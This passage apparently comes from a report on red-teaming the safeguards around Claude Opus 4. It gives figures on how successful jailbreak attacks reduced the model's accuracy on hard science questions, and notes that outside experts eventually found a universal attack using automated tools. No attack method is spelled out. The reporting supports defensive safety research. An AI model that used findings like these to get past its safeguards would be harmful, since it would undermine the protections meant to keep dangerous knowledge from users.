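Successful attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks of the kind that got past the previous generation cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues still see a risk, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

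The result also depends on who is attacking. Red teamers in the same programme found no attack on an intermediate version of the system that worked for all the target questions. Outside experts later found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.
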